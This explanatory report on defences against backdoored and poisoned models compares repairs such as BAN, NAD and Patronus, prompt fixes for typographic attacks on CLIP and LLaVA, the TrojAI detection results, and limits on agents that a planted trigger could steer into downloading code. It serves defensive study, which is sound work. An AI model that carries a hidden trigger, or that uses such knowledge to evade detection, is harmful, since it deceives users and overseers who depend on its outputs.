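The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. BAN repairs the model by fine-tuning it while disturbing its neurons, and NAD does so by fine-tuning it to match a clean model's internal attention.

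| Planted trigger | Original trigger after BAN | New perturbations after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New perturbations after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that both repairs had nearly always worked. Similarly, unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on images with the original trigger and correct labels, usually brought that trigger's success rate close to chance, but the new perturbations often remained highly effective. Even after the model was trained to unlearn the new perturbations, freshly computed ones still succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10.

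The paper concludes that the repairs leave the backdoor itself in place, which is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers computed a separate perturbation for each image, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, and most image classifiers are vulnerable to such attacks even without a backdoor. Before any repair, an attack without the second term succeeded at least 97% of the time on three of the four backdoored CIFAR-10 models, changing each pixel by no more than about 3% of its range. The paper does not report the same attacks on clean models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor.

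Another experiment does show that the direction matters. In an unrepaired model, the researchers moved clean images' features along d by 60% of the distance the trigger would have moved them, and the average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90%. Repeating this on repaired and clean models would help settle the question.

Whichever explanation is right, a defender should run a new search on the repaired model instead of just retesting the old triggers. The same applies to natural backdoors, which have no original trigger to remove.

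### Patronus for pretrained language models

An organisation that downloads a pretrained language model can use Patronus, a defence by Zhao and colleagues against backdoors that survive fine-tuning. Patronus needs the model's weights and a small amount of clean text, but not the poisoned data. It searches for triggers by starting with several random words and replacing them step by step until inserting them into different sentences makes the model's representations of those sentences form a tight, separate cluster. A natural trigger may shift the representations too little for this search to find it.

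The organisation can then block inputs that contain the triggers, or fine-tune the model on its own task using each example both with and without the triggers. The table shows success rates for one attack on BERT. The rates for a clean model are above zero because the trigger words sometimes change its answers too.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | After fine-tuning with found triggers |
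|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Offensive language | 30.9% | 100% | 29.9% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 78.0% | 3.6% |
| Spam in the Enron emails | 0.4% | 58.6% | 0.7% |

Accuracy on clean text did not fall. Patronus can also repair the pretrained model before anyone chooses a task, by training it to represent sentences the same way with and without the triggers. This repair was sometimes less complete than fine-tuning on the task. On offensive language, a related attack still succeeded 45.6% of the time after the earlier repair, compared with 31.1% after fine-tuning.

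On its most thorough setting, Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were whole words split into several tokens. The search took at most about an hour per model. Zhao and colleagues argue that the missed triggers don't matter much, because all the triggers lead to a shared region of the model's feature space and repairing that region disables them together. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that different triggers produce clearly separate clusters, a separation the search relies on.

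### Telling a vision-language model about the artefact

Users who cannot edit a model's weights can sometimes reduce the damage by changing its prompt. Models like CLIP classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog". If an attacker has written "cat" on a picture of a dog, a description like "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it" can match both the dog and the word, so the model can still classify the image as a dog.

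Qraitem and colleagues extended this idea to logos and other graphics. One program reads any text in the image, another detects graphical symbols, and the system adds a description of both to the prompt. For LLaVA, which combines an image encoder with a language model, they prompted the model itself to describe any text or graphics in the image.

Even with the largest reduction, 15%, an attack that had worked 90% of the time would still work about three quarters of the time. The reduction was smallest for graphics without text, probably because a phrase such as "a round brown logo" describes a picture less precisely than a quotation describes a word. Text remained the most effective form of attack even with the new prompts. The method also depends on the detector finding the artefact, which is harder when the artefact is small or faint.

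### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a US intelligence programme whose final report appeared in January 2026, gave several research teams clean and poisoned models and asked them to tell the two apart. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Statistical analysis of a model's weights was faster, but it worked best on small models with known clean and poisoned examples for comparison. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than using only one team's.

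In 12 rounds of the competition, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. If one model in 1,000 on a download site were poisoned, a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate would flag about 70 clean models for every poisoned one, even if it caught every poisoned model.

Some of these alarms could point to real natural weaknesses. The wrongly flagged models tended to have had more training against adversarial noise, and in one round half of them had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. These patterns did not hold in every round, and the analysis could not show what caused the alarms.

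The test team also searched for natural triggers directly by optimising patches on road-sign classifiers. Patches that covered 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, never succeeded more than 80% of the time unless they overlapped with a planted trigger's source or target class. The planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's results. But the patch tests used a round in which most detectors wrongly flagged only one of 108 clean models, so they provide little evidence about the rounds with many false alarms.

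Another test for natural weaknesses, which needs no optimisation, compares a model's error rate on one class under different conditions, such as the time of day a satellite took the picture. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other hours by 14.3 standard errors. The team tried many time windows and reported the largest difference, but a gap this size is very unlikely to be chance. The cause could still be something else that varies with the hour, such as the country in the picture.

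For language models, the programme measured how much attention poisoned models pay to a planted trigger word, but it didn't test any natural triggers. Its final report describes the complete removal of a known backdoor as an unsolved problem. It also calls large language models a security crisis, because they have too many possible inputs for conventional searches to be practical. It recommends combining safeguards, including checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs and continuous monitoring.

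### Options for someone who cannot retrain the model

Someone who can't retrain a model from scratch could switch to another base model. In Qraitem and colleagues' tests, SigLIP and LLaVA were moderately less vulnerable than CLIP. Artefacts often work on several models, so testing a candidate with the suspected artefacts before switching is worthwhile. Switching may not help if the weakness comes from the fine-tuning data.

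If the user can identify the artefact and has the resources to fine-tune the model, they can add the artefact at random to examples of every class and fine-tune all the layers, as Salman and colleagues did with the yellow square.

Running two models trained on different data, and acting only when they agree, can also limit the damage. If a trigger works on 80% of inputs for one model and 30% for the other, the attack succeeds at most 30% of the time. But the models will also disagree on some ordinary inputs, and a person would have to review those. If the models are 95% and 93% accurate, they could disagree on up to 12% of inputs.

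The remaining option is to limit the damage a wrong output can cause, which also protects against triggers that nobody has found. For example, a separate program that scans suggested code for hard-coded keys would catch an insecure snippet no matter how high a trigger had moved it in the search results. A team that uses a model to find vulnerabilities can also keep running conventional analysis tools on code the model judges safe.

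Limits matter most for agents, because their outputs are actions. An agent that can reach only approved addresses could still produce the command that Hu and colleagues planted, but the download would fail. Requiring a person to approve any command that installs software or sends data elsewhere would also help, as long as the person reads the command itself instead of relying on the agent's description.
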